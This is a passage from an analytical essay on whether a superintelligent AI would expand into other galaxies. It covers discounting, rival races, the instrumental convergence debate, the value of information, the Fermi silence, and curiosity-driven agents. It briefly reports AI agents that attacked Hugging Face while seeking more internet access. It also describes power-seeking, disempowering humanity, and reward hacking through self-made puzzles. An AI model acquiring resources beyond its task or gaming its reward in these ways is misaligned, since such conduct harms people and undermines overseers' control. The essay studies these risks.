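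The discounter would face the same trade-off at each new star, so it would probably spread through the whole Galaxy in short steps, stopping where the next step was too long. Even a galaxy of 10^12 stars would not be worth a kilogram of matter to it if the wait were more than about 10,000 years. The discounter would never reach Andromeda unless stray stars between the galaxies allowed it to make the journey in short steps.

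Most of this expansion would matter very little to the agent that started it. If its probes spread at a constant speed through evenly scattered stars, the number of new stars reached each year would grow with the square of the elapsed time, while the value of each star would fall exponentially. About 99.7% of the total value would come from stars reached in the first thousand years. The agent would have a strong interest in stars within a few hundred light years and a very weak interest in the rest of the Galaxy, although it would eventually take those stars too.

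Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, usually assume that the system maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* mentions this assumption as a limitation of earlier theorems about power. A system trained this way might not discount when it pursues its own final goals, but nobody can assume that it would be patient enough to want another galaxy.

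### Taking a region before a rival does

An agent with no use for a galaxy might still want to keep it from others. The guardian would have reason to worry if a cube-maker controlled Andromeda, because the cube-maker would eventually want the matter in the guardian's planet too. Sending a probe to claim Andromeda first might take fewer resources than fighting an opponent with a galaxy's worth of weapons. The guardian therefore has a reason to occupy space on the same scale as the cube-maker, even though its goal is modest. The discounter would hardly care about an enemy that could not arrive for 2.5 million years.

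An agent also loses more by delaying if it has rivals. Suppose two agents live a distance D apart, their probes travel at the same speed *v*, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If one launches T years late, the border between them will be (D − vT)/2 from the late agent's home. With probes moving at half the speed of light, every thousand years of delay moves the border 250 light years closer. An agent without rivals would lose almost nothing by such a delay, but one with a rival in its own galaxy would have more reason to hurry.

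Bostrom notes that an agent that starts late may find all accessible resources already taken. He adds that an agent unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic questions that nobody yet fully understands and that could seriously qualify his predictions. Two guardians uncertain about each other's goals might race for galaxies that neither wanted, or they might stay quiet to avoid a conflict.

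The case for occupying a region early assumes that it is easier to hold than to capture. A probe with a payload of a few grams would need time to build defenses, and a rival arriving with better weapons could take over. If attackers usually had the advantage, early occupation would be worth much less. The motive also depends on a reasonable chance that a rival exists, which makes evidence about other civilizations valuable even to an agent with no interest in astronomy.

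### Whether goals really converge

The resource argument applies what Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Several philosophers have recently challenged this thesis. Most focus on whether AI would seize power from humanity, but their arguments also bear on whether it would try to acquire distant galaxies.

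In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think seeking power is one of them. He warns that the claim about power can become true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, every agent has a use for it. The claim about resources could also become true by definition if "resources" means whatever an agent finds useful. If the word means matter and energy, as in the argument about space, then whether the matter in a remote galaxy would be useful has to be settled separately for each agent.

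*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines power in a way that does not depend on what the agent wants. An agent's power is the range of outcomes it could bring about, together with the probabilities it could give them. One result is that an agent with randomly chosen goals would almost certainly prefer a position that extends this range in every direction, so that it could improve its chances whatever it was trying to do. It would also accept at least a small risk to reach that position. Extra energy and computing power come close to providing such a position.

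But nearly every real choice opens some possibilities and closes others, and the paper also proves that in such cases no ranking of positions by power works for all goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One choice would let an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other would let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely. An agent happy with nine of the ten outcomes would make the first choice, because that would guarantee a good result. An agent happy with only one would make the second, because its chance of success would be 25% instead of 11%. The guardian is more like the first agent, because it mainly wants to prevent a few disasters. If expansion weakened the defenses at home, the guardian might reject a plan that the cube-maker would accept.

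The paper finds instrumental convergence most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. A superintelligence with no rivals and reliable probes would come about as close to absolute power as physics allows. But the paper does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may decline to pursue something useful. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. This is a strong objection to the claim that an AI would disempower humanity, since the AI would have to want power badly enough to accept a catastrophe. The objection is weaker for an empty galaxy, because an agent with ordinary human scruples could take it without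 harming anyone. An agent that wanted to leave nature undisturbed might still refuse, and if the galaxy has inhabitants, the objection is just as strong as it is for humanity.

Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It models an agent's situation as a network of states, each with a reward. If the rewards are shuffled among the states, then for most shuffles the agent's best choice is the one that keeps more states within reach. A machine that is switched off stays in one state forever, so under most shuffles the agent would avoid this. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. One could similarly argue that most agents would leave home, because leaving puts far more places within reach than staying does.

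In reply, Thorstad replaces the "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might spend its time counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to enter it. One could accept this result, in which case there is an easy way to keep machines harmless. This is less reassuring about expansion, because a bigger simulated world needs more hardware, and the agent might gather matter to build it. Alternatively, one could say that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being off. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, which seriously weakens any argument that only counts places.

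He also objects that shuffled rewards are weak evidence about the goals a real agent is likely to have. There are many ways to harm an old lady and few ways to help her across the street, but a decent person doesn't want to help her by luck. Upbringing shapes people's values, and training shapes a machine's. This seems right, and it means that a forecast about galaxies needs evidence about the goals developers will actually produce. As Thorstad describes Gallow's work, a superintelligence may tend to prefer choices that keep its options open. Claiming a galaxy would do that, but dismantling it would destroy options, so such an agent might hold a galaxy for a long time without using it.

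Thorstad doubts that training will produce agents that pursue one goal at any cost. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how an agent would behave while working on a difficult task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked hard to get better internet access. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, said they often treated this as a general capability that might be useful to the group, without a specific plan for using it. This is evidence that trained systems can seek resources for broad instrumental reasons. Those agents were working on tasks that lasted days, however, so their behavior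 doesn't show whether any system would keep gathering resources for the millions of years it takes to reach another galaxy.

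## Distant regions as useful information

An agent with no use for a galaxy's matter may still want to know about the galaxy, because the knowledge could improve its decisions. The cube-maker, for example, would want to know whether a galaxy contains anything hostile before sending probes there. Decision theorists can calculate how much such knowledge is worth. For an agent like the cube-maker, a few facts about distant regions are worth a great deal, and nearly all the others are worth nothing.

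### What a survey is worth

The value of information is the utility an agent expects if it learns something before it chooses, minus the utility it expects if it chooses now. In symbols:

VOI = E[maxₐ E(U(a) | observation)] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here *a* is an action, U(a) is its utility, and E is an average weighted by the agent's probabilities. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the quantity for an ideal agent, which always takes the best action given its beliefs. No other agent with the same information could do better on average.

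Suppose an agent is deciding whether to send a probe to a distant region. Launching reduces its utility by 1. It then gains 100 if the region is empty, or loses 500 through conflict if the region is occupied. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the region is occupied and launches without looking, its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 − 1 = 39. With a perfect survey, it would launch only if the region was empty, so its expected utility would be 0.9 × 99 = 89.1. The survey is therefore worth 50.1. If the chance of occupation is only 0.1%, the same survey is worth about 0.5, because it would rarely change the agent's decision.

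A survey is worth most to an agent that is nearly undecided. In this example, an agent without a survey would launch if the chance of occupation was below 16.5% and stay home otherwise. A perfect survey is worth almost 83 when that chance is 16.5%, but only about 1 when it is 99%, because the agent would already be staying home and would almost certainly be right.

If the agent knows that the region is empty, learning the exact positions of the stars there is worth nothing to it, because it would launch regardless of where they were. Most detailed structure is similarly worthless to the cube-maker. But whether a particular region has inhabitants is also a detail that no general law would reveal, and in the example knowing it is worth half a galaxy.

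### Free information and its price

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. An agent that makes an observation first can choose the best act separately for each possible result, whereas an agent that chooses now must pick one act to cover them all. Let f(j,k) be the utility of act *j* when the result is *k*, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then

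Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first. The two sides are equal only if the same act would be best whatever the agent saw, as with the positions of the stars. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that the result also holds for an agent whose observations shift its probabilities without making it certain of anything. But unreliable evidence can lose all of its value. Suppose the survey detects 80% of occupied regions and raises a false alarm for 20% of empty ones. At a 10% chance of occupation, the survey is worth about 22 instead of 50.1. At 0.1% it is worth nothing, because even an alarm would raise the chance of occupation only to about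 0.4%, which is too low to stop the launch.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and expects to choose rationally afterward. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, add that the agent's acts must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. They also note that information can leave people worse off when others respond to their acquiring it. A visible scout might have this effect. If the inhabitants attacked anyone who scouted them, a survey would save only the cost of the launch, so it would be worth 0.1 at a 10% chance of occupation. At 20%, an agent that would otherwise have stayed home would lose an expected 20.8 by scouting.

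A telescope avoids this problem, but Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, warn that even passive listening could be dangerous. A signal might, for example, contain a program that harmed whoever ran it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a more everyday exception, a reader who refuses to hear how a crime novel ends because that would spoil the book. A knowledge-seeker that especially valued discovering things itself might refuse a free catalogue of the galaxies for the same reason.

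The assumption that matters most in practice is that the information is free. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026), which restates and proves the theorem, points out that if inspection cost nothing, buyers would want to inspect more and more at each step. Similarly, if observation were free, every ideal agent would be willing to watch every galaxy forever. But mapping planets in another galaxy would take enormous mirrors, and the cube-maker could turn that material into cubes instead. If a survey cost 5 units in the example, the agent would carry it out at a 10% chance of occupation but not at 0.1%.

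Inspecting a region with a probe may also take fewer resources than surveying it from home. If a probe could inspect a region from a safe distance and leave unnoticed, the agent would lose only the resources used for the launch when the region was occupied. Its expected gain without a survey would be 0.9 × 99 − 0.1 × 1 = 89, and a survey from home would add just 0.1. Probes with this ability would therefore make much astronomy unnecessary. Observations from home would still help with decisions before launch, such as how many probes to send and how soon.

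### Facts that could change a decision

A better measurement of the dust between galaxies could change how many probes an agent sends, and a better measurement of dark energy could change how long it plans to make its fuel last. An agent might also find new physics in events it could not reproduce at home, such as neutron star collisions, and use what it learned to build better machines.

Distant regions are particularly useful for learning about rare dangers. Suppose some kind of stellar explosion sterilizes the planets around a typical star once in a billion years. A guardian that watched only its own star might wait hundreds of millions of years for its first example, which would sterilize the planets it was guarding. If it watched a billion stars, it would see about one example a year. Any billion stars would do, so long as they were similar to its own.

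An agent that discounts the future too heavily to occupy distant galaxies can still benefit from observing them, because their light is arriving now.

Information about good targets has limited value. Launching a probe takes so little of a Dyson swarm's energy that the cube-maker would probably send probes to every galaxy in reach without ranking the galaxies first. Ranking would matter more to the discounter, which would want to start with the best of the nearby stars.

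In the survey example, information about rivals is the most valuable, but a survey of a distant region is always out of date. If a probe left for Andromeda at half the speed of light, a rival would have 7.5 million years to appear between the moment shown in the agent's observations and the probe's arrival. Our ancestors evolved from apes into a species that practices astronomy in roughly that time. No telescope could therefore provide the example's perfect survey for another galaxy, and surveys get worse with distance.

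### What a machine would make of a silent sky

In a forum post titled *What would an ultra-intelligent machine make of the great filter?*, the economist James Miller asked what such a machine should conclude if it found no trace of extraterrestrial intelligence, calculated that many star systems should have produced star-faring civilizations, and realized that it could easily send out self-replicating probes.

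Miller guessed that a superintelligence would accept the zoo hypothesis, that advanced civilizations know about us and deliberately leave us alone. He was also puzzled that nobody seems to have turned off the stars, which radiate almost all their energy into empty space. He reasoned that either energy is not scarce for advanced civilizations, which would mean the laws of thermodynamics are wrong, or the starlight is an illusion, perhaps because we live in a computer simulation.

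Readers objected that nobody can make the calculation Miller describes, because nobody knows how likely life is to begin, and that the machine might reasonably conclude it was the first. The silent sky strengthens this objection. Suppose the machine starts out 99.9% sure that civilizations are common, and that if they are, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them would stay hidden and leave the stars burning. If they are not common, it would expect silence. After seeing the silent sky, it should be about 91% sure that civilizations are not common. To reach Miller's conclusion, it would need to start out even surer of the calculation or find it much less surprising that they would all hide.

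The forum post *Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* gives another answer, that aggressive expansion must be a losing strategy. It argues that other civilizations have probably built superintelligences in the past 13.8 billion years, yet we see no galaxy-wide expansion by AI. This argument relies on the same uncertain estimate of how common civilizations are. If there were no earlier superintelligences, we can't infer from the lack of visible expansion which strategies work.

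The machine would still face a 9% chance of hidden neighbors. With the costs in the survey example, a perfect survey would then be worth about 45, although civilizations that good at hiding might fool the survey as well. The machine could also test its calculation closer to home by trying to make life from simple chemicals under many different conditions, or by looking for life on planets around nearby stars. It might learn more from either about how common civilizations are than from watching another billion quiet galaxies.

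Finding that a civilization had failed could be even more useful than finding nothing. Scientific American's *How to Search for Dead Cosmic Civilizations* suggests looking for burnt planetary surfaces, abandoned megastructures, and atmospheres full of poisonous gas with no sign of life. Some relics might be drifting through our solar system. In *Astronomy, space exploration and the Great Filter*, JoshuaZ (2015) argues that humans could use astronomy to find out where others went wrong and avoid the same mistakes. JoshuaZ concedes that many disasters would be undetectable without far better instruments, and that the money might be better spent on other ways of reducing risk.

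A superintelligence would have better instruments than we do and face different risks. It would want to know what destroys civilizations that already have machines like itself. If it found a hundred half-built Dyson swarms and no finished ones, it would have a good reason to stop building its own until it understood why. It would learn much less from a single ruin, since any one civilization might have been unlucky.

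The absence of ruins is harder to interpret. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that if there are no other civilizations within view, and the reason lies in our past, we should raise our estimate of how often natural disasters such as gamma-ray bursts sterilize planets, which would concern the guardian. But the silence also supports every other explanation for the rarity of civilizations, including that life hardly ever starts, so the estimate might not rise very far. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, propose narrowing the possibilities by searching for signs of life and signs of technology on the same planets. If both were common, the hardest step would probably be behind us, but a universe full of simple life without technology would be more worrying.

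### Simulating civilizations instead of finding them

An agent that wanted to know how common its rivals were might not need to look for them. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) propose that an advanced intelligence would simulate many possible civilizations to learn how often they arise and what they do. They call this a "Fermi simulation", after the puzzle of why we see no aliens. Their main interest is whether we might be living in one, but the proposal also bears on how much a superintelligence would need to observe distant regions.

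The simulations could vary the starting conditions on a planet, follow the civilization that developed, and record what kind of AI it built. Turchin and colleagues expect a superintelligence to want to know what proportion of the AIs that might exist elsewhere are dangerous. It might also want to predict the behavior of AIs it could never contact. Each could then act on its prediction of the other as if they had made a deal, an idea known as acausal trade.

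Turchin and colleagues estimate that simulating one human mind would take between 10^15 and 10^20 operations per second, so a civilization of ten billion minds would take between 10^25 and 10^30. Today's AI chips perform very roughly a trillion operations per joule, so a Dyson swarm that used a third of the Sun's power could run at least a hundred million such civilizations at once. Studying how civilizations behave would not require simulating every atom in the observable universe, which would take more than 10^80 operations per second, far beyond any swarm.

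The low estimate covers only the simulation of minds, however. A simulation that began with intelligent beings could help the agent predict whether they would build probes or destroy themselves, but not how often such beings evolve. To predict that, the agent would also have to simulate the chemistry in which life begins, which would take much more computation. If life starts on only one suitable planet in a trillion, a straightforward simulation would have to cover about a trillion planets to produce one with life. The agent would need a theory that let it skip most of the lifeless planets, and it could not be sure the theory was right without some evidence from real planets.

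A simulation also could not reveal who lives in Andromeda. Turchin and colleagues accept that even a very accurate simulation could not predict the real world exactly, because of quantum uncertainty and the world's complexity. An agent could use simulations to find out that one galaxy in a thousand has inhabitants, but it would have to observe or visit galaxies to find out which one. Even so, knowing the average might greatly reduce how much it needs to observe. In the survey example, an agent that lowered its estimate of occupation from 10% to 0.1% would still launch, but it would no longer spend 5 units on a survey first.

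### When to stop looking

The more an agent has learned, the less it usually gains from the next observation. It has to choose between learning more and using what it already knows, which decision theorists call the exploration-exploitation tradeoff. In the textbook example, a player faces many levers that give different rewards and doesn't have time to pull them all. The best strategy is to try some of them, learn how much the rewards vary, and then keep pulling the best one until time runs out.

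*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It gives the example of a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and cannot work out the best recipe in advance. If it had a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, never making the same one twice. Once it expected only negligible improvement from further trials, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best kind it had found and never experiment again.

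A calculation shows why the experiments could take up such a small share. Suppose every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely for a new recipe. The best of *n* recipes then scores 100n/(n + 1) on average, which is about 91 after ten tries, 99 after a hundred and 99.9 after a thousand. If the agent were going to eat a trillion cheesecakes and had to decide in advance how many to use as experiments, its best choice would be about 1.4 million, or one in 700,000. An agent with more resources would run more experiments but use a smaller fraction of its resources on them.

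The agent in this story uses a galaxy as a kitchen and has no interest in what was there before, so any galaxy of the right size would do. But the returns from studying natural regions diminish in a similar way. Suppose an agent starts by treating every possible frequency of rivals as equally likely, then surveys one region after another and finds them all empty. After *n* empty regions, it should put the chance that the next one is occupied at 1/(n + 2), a rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. After 8 regions the chance is 10%, so a perfect survey of the next region is worth 50.1 units. After 998 it is 0.1%, and the survey is worth 0.5. If each survey used resources worth 1 unit, the agent would stop after about 500 regions, even with 20 billion galaxies in reach. This calculation ignores the little that each survey reveals about the remaining regions and assumes that all regions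 are broadly alike.

An agent that followed such a rule too strictly might miss something important that it had not thought of. The textbook formula requires a list of possible answers and the value of each, and an agent cannot list answers that have not occurred to it. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that a machine could learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. People investigate a strange squawking noise in the bathroom at once, may glance at a discolored patch of ground, and do not check each morning that their hands are still attached. A superintelligence could work out a similar policy and keep improving it, without feeling anything like human curiosity.

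The reply is convincing for oddities that resemble earlier ones. Past experience would be a poor guide to something wholly new, so the agent would have to set aside part of its budget without being able to calculate the right amount. With the resources of a galaxy, it could set aside a generous amount. It might examine every star that dimmed in a way it could not explain and still leave billions of ordinary red dwarfs uncatalogued.

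## Curiosity as an end in itself

The cube-maker would stop surveying galaxies once further surveys could no longer improve its plans. The knowledge-seeker has no such stopping point, because it wants the knowledge itself. Its behavior would depend on what counts as knowledge, which researchers who build curious machines have had to define precisely because a machine needs a number to maximize. Depending on the definition, an agent might catalogue every planet within reach or watch a screen of random dots forever.

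### Interest as compression progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) proposes that data interests an agent as long as the agent is learning to describe it more briefly. Someone who knows Newton's law of gravity can replace a long record of falling apples with a short rule and a few starting heights. Discovering the law is therefore very interesting, but watching another apple fall afterwards is not.

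His agent stores its whole history of observations, *h*. It also has a compressor, *p*, a program that looks for patterns and uses them to shorten the record. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits the compressor needs to describe the history. When the agent improves its compressor, its reward is the number of bits it saves:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Both compressors have to describe the same history. Otherwise the agent's score would change merely because it had seen more.

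Suppose a rover is rewarded for finding shorter ways to store its data, and its record of the temperature on some planet takes up 10,000 bits. The rover then notices that the temperature rises and falls once a day. It can store the daily cycle once and add only the departures from it, which might take 4,000 bits, so its reward is the 6,000 bits it saved. If a second planet has the same cycle, the rover can store that planet's record compactly from the start and gets almost no reward. Graziano, Glasmachers and colleagues use a similar example in *Artificial Curiosity for Autonomous Space Exploration* to explain how a space probe could choose what to study without waiting for instructions from Earth. The probe would examine a phenomenon until it understood it, then turn to something else.

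Schmidhuber describes two kinds of boring data. An agent that sits in the dark soon has nothing left to compress, and an agent that watches white noise never finds anything it can compress. Most interesting data lies between these extremes, and where it lies changes as the agent learns. Graziano and colleagues point out that a course in advanced statistics bores a child but may fascinate a student who has the background. They add that an agent can't easily tell a random phenomenon from a pattern it has failed to find. The digits of pi pass any simple statistical test for randomness, although a short program can produce them.

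### Rewards for information

Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes a more abstract curious agent. It needs no rewards from a teacher, because its only goal is to explore its world completely. The agent has unlimited computing power and starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world works. It gives each hypothesis a weight, w, and updates the weights by the rules of probability. The probability it gives to an observation *e* is then

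ξ(e) = Σ w_ν ν(e)

where ν(e) is the probability of *e* if hypothesis ν is true. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare three versions of the agent that differ only in their reward:

| Agent | Reward | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(e) | An observation the agent thought improbable |
| Shannon | −log ξ(e) | The same, with no upper limit for very improbable observations |
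| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | Ent(w before) − Ent(w after) | An observation that makes the agent less uncertain about which hypothesis is true |

Ent(w) is the entropy of the weights, −Σ w log w, which is zero when the agent is certain of one hypothesis.

In a world without chance, only what an agent doesn't yet know can surprise it, so all three versions seek knowledge. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that the Shannon and KL agents both learn to act optimally in the long run in any such world whose behavior a computer could calculate. The two agents value random events differently. If a screen shows one of about a million equally likely patterns each second, every new pattern is worth 20 bits to the Shannon agent, however long it has been watching. A perfect survey of a galaxy with a 10% chance of having inhabitants is worth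 an average of only 0.47 bits, so one second of noise is worth more than surveying forty such galaxies. The KL agent also gets an average of 0.47 bits from the survey, but it gets nothing from the patterns if it already knows that the screen is random.

Aslanides and colleagues tested knowledge-seeking agents in simulated mazes. They report that the Square and Shannon agents can get "hooked on noise" and stay at a tile that produces random observations. The KL agent explores better when chance is involved. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) also shows that the KL agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, where it would have little left to learn. A superintelligence of this kind would likewise want to record the light of distant galaxies before it fades and the chance to learn from it is lost.

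### The noisy television

In 1990, Schmidhuber described his first curious system, which earned rewards in proportion to its prediction errors. The following year, he pointed out that such a system would concentrate on whatever was random or too hard for it. Researchers now call this the noisy television problem, because a television showing random pictures could hold such an agent's attention indefinitely. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the system for improvements in its predictions instead.

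*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), by Yuri Burda and colleagues, reports the best-known tests of curiosity as an end in itself. The researchers trained agents on 54 games and simulated tasks, with prediction error as the only reward. Many learned to play surprisingly well, partly because dying often returns a player to a familiar opening scene, where there is little prediction error to earn. The researchers then put a television in a maze and gave the agent a remote control that changed the picture at random. The agent took far longer to learn to reach the goal, although it sometimes succeeded after enough training.

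The remote control mattered because an earlier method had made agents ignore most things they could not affect, and an agent with a remote control does affect the television. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this weakness led Burda and colleagues to random network distillation. The agent feeds each observation into a fixed neural network with random weights and tries to predict the output. It earns a reward when it predicts poorly, because that usually means it has seen nothing similar before. Chance matters less under this method because the agent no longer has to predict what will happen next.

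Randomness can still affect how a curious agent explores. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports an experiment in a four-room maze, where one room contained a number that changed at random with every step. An agent using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained only to reach a goal. The noise lowered the first agent's success rate by about 11% and the second's by about 8%, so the practical difference was small. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls attraction to noise an open problem and proposes a new way to reward learning progress. It cites evidence that people also monitor their own progress when they explore.

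A superintelligence whose only reward was surprise might therefore stay at home. A lump of radioactive material and a detector would produce unpredictable numbers for a very long time, and numbers from Andromeda would be no more surprising. If it could raise its score by running more detectors at once, it might want other galaxies, but only for the same reason as the cube-maker.

### What would be interesting about a galaxy

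A compression-seeker, meaning an agent that wants only Schmidhuber's reward, would find most of a galaxy dull. Studying the first few thousand red dwarfs would help it improve its theory of how such stars and their planets form. After that, it could describe each new system with the theory and a list of numbers that the theory can't predict, such as the sizes of all the craters on a moon. It couldn't compress those numbers, so they would give it no reward.

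Living things offer more to learn. A genome contains repeated genes, traces of shared ancestry and solutions to physical problems, and an agent can shorten its records by recognizing them. Intelligent beings would add languages, technologies and institutions. Graziano and colleagues measure what two records *a* and *b* have in common by

S(a, b) = L(a) + L(b) − L(a + b)

where L is the length of a record after compression. If the genetic records of two planets took 10 gigabytes each separately, but only 15 together, the agent would save 5 gigabytes by studying them side by side. The overlap might come from a common ancestor, or from evolution reaching the same solution twice. A second inhabited planet could therefore teach the agent something new about the first.

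Even so, much of a planet's history is accidental. A compression-seeker would want to know how empires tend to rise and fall, but would have little interest in the name of every emperor.

Whether the KL agent seeks such details depends on its hypotheses. In one experiment, Aslanides and colleagues gave it a map of the maze, so it was uncertain only about the location of a reward dispenser. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. In another, it was uncertain about each tile separately. By step 440 of one run, it had discovered over 90% of the maze and was still learning from tiles it had already visited. Similarly, a superintelligence whose hypotheses covered only the laws of nature might need only a sample of galaxies, while one whose hypotheses also covered the state of every planet would seek to observe every planet.

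A knowledge-seeker that values detail seems most defensible if it values only detail that improves its later predictions, because it can then ignore a television showing random noise. Learning about an ocean on a distant planet improves those predictions, since the ocean will usually still be there on the next visit, but seeing one random picture on a screen doesn't help the agent predict the next one.

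Leike and Hutter give their knowledge-seeking agents a finite lifetime and count only what the agent learns within it. A probe's report from Andromeda would take millions of years to arrive, so an agent that stayed home and had a shorter lifetime would have no reason to send the probe.

### Puzzles made at home

A compression-seeker might also find an easier source of reward than astronomy. It could build a device that chose a secret key at random, used it to encrypt a long string of zeros, and displayed the result. The output would look like noise until the device revealed the key, when the agent could replace the whole record with a short program. Compressing a terabyte of encrypted zeros this way would save almost 8 trillion bits, more than the agent could save by perfectly explaining its records of sixty galaxies, at 15 gigabytes per galaxy. It could then repeat the process with another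 device.

Yudkowsky made essentially this objection after Schmidhuber presented his theory at a conference in 2009. It is a strong objection to the idea that a compression-seeker would spend its time on science and art. Schmidhuber's examples of curious behavior come from children, artists and scientists, who have other motives and can't make unlimited puzzles for themselves. A superintelligence would not have those other motives, and it could make as many puzzles as it wanted.

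The trick would not work on the KL agent. A typical key is 256 bits long, so learning it can reduce the agent's uncertainty by at most 256 bits, however much data it unlocks. The agent also has unlimited computing power, so it could work out the key from the encrypted data. No real machine has unlimited computing power, though, and an approximate version of the agent might have other weaknesses.

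### When interest runs out

Corbet's paper about bored explorers assumes that technology levels off not far above our own, so it doesn't directly describe a superintelligence. A superintelligence would learn more from each example than people do, so it might get bored after fewer stars.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom separates the feeling of boredom from the question of whether anything interesting is left. A mind that could edit itself could remove the feeling, so a machine need not grow weary as Corbet's explorers do. But removing boredom would not give it anything new to discover. If the number of deep truths about nature is limited, an advanced civilization may find most of them early and have only smaller ones left.

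Each new inhabited planet could teach an agent less than the one before. If the *n*th planet taught it 1/*n* as much as the first, the first thousand would together teach it about 7.5 times as much as the first, and the next thousand would add only 0.7 times as much. A person might stop then to do other things. An agent that wanted only knowledge would continue as long as another planet offered more knowledge than any other use of the same resources, and launching one more probe would take few resources.

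Mathematics and experiments at home might be the strongest competitors with distant regions for a curious agent's attention. Schmidhuber says that his agent loses interest in data that would take more effort to compress than other data. Observing distant stars takes a long time, whereas a computer can produce new mathematical patterns immediately. The agent could also never be sure that it had finished with its old records, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given set of data. It might explore other galaxies with probes while using most of its computers for mathematics.

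If the KL agent did learn everything it could, it would have no preference among actions. It wandered harmlessly in the maze only because no harmful actions were available there. If it had nothing left to learn from a galaxy, it would have no reason to protect or destroy that galaxy.

### Musk's argument about humanity

Elon Musk has argued since 2023, when he founded the AI company xAI, that curiosity could make a superintelligence safe. He told a television interviewer that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy people, because we are "an interesting part of the universe". At the launch of xAI that July, he said that humanity is "just much more interesting than not-humanity".

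Musk is probably right that a planet with people on it offers more patterns to learn than the same planet without them, at least to an agent that hasn't studied people yet. But the agent would be choosing between humanity and whatever else it could do with the Earth. It might learn more by building a telescope out of the planet, or by running many simulated societies. In a forum post, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares responds to arguments like Musk's by saying that keeping humans around is not the most effective way to satisfy a drive for curiosity.

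An agent can also be interested in something without caring about its welfare. A biologist may find a beetle fascinating and still pin it to a board. An agent that wanted to understand people would learn a good deal by leaving them alone, but it might learn more from unethical experiments. On Schmidhuber's theory, whatever is interesting eventually becomes boring. An agent that had recorded humanity in enough detail could also go on studying the record without the people. Musk's argument gives a curious agent a reason to look carefully before it destroys anything, which could matter a great deal if it needed a long time to look, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to let people flourish.

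### Whether a superintelligence would be curious

Schmidhuber expects machines to explore the Galaxy because they are curious. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports a 2016 talk in which he predicted trillions of self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, and colonization of the Galaxy a few million years later. The headline gets the colonization date wrong. He said that AIs would be scientists and set their own goals. His theory of interest doesn't support this forecast very well, since a machine that looks for new ways to compress data would lose interest in ordinary stars long before it had visited them all. His other argument, that most resources are in space, gives a better reason to keep expanding.

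Schmidhuber has a separate argument for building curiosity into machines. An agent that rarely gets rewards may learn nothing for a long time unless it explores. In principle, a sufficiently powerful learner could discover that exploring is useful, but this might take an enormous amount of computation. Schmidhuber therefore recommends building in curiosity from the start. He cites his own experiments, in which a reward for curiosity helped systems collect other rewards faster. A commenter on Soares's post similarly argues that a superintelligence might be able to plan its way to curious behavior, but that a system would have to become superintelligent first.

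Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that an agent can get the benefits of exploring by calculating the value of information. They think people who overlook this are imagining only two kinds of mind, one that delights in discovery and one that never investigates anything. Their example, a cube-maker, would refuse a pill that made it enjoy discovery for its own sake, because it would then spend resources on discoveries instead of cubes. They compare the pill to a drug that makes people love opening car doors. Drivers open car doors all the time, but a driver who loved doing it might never get to the shops.

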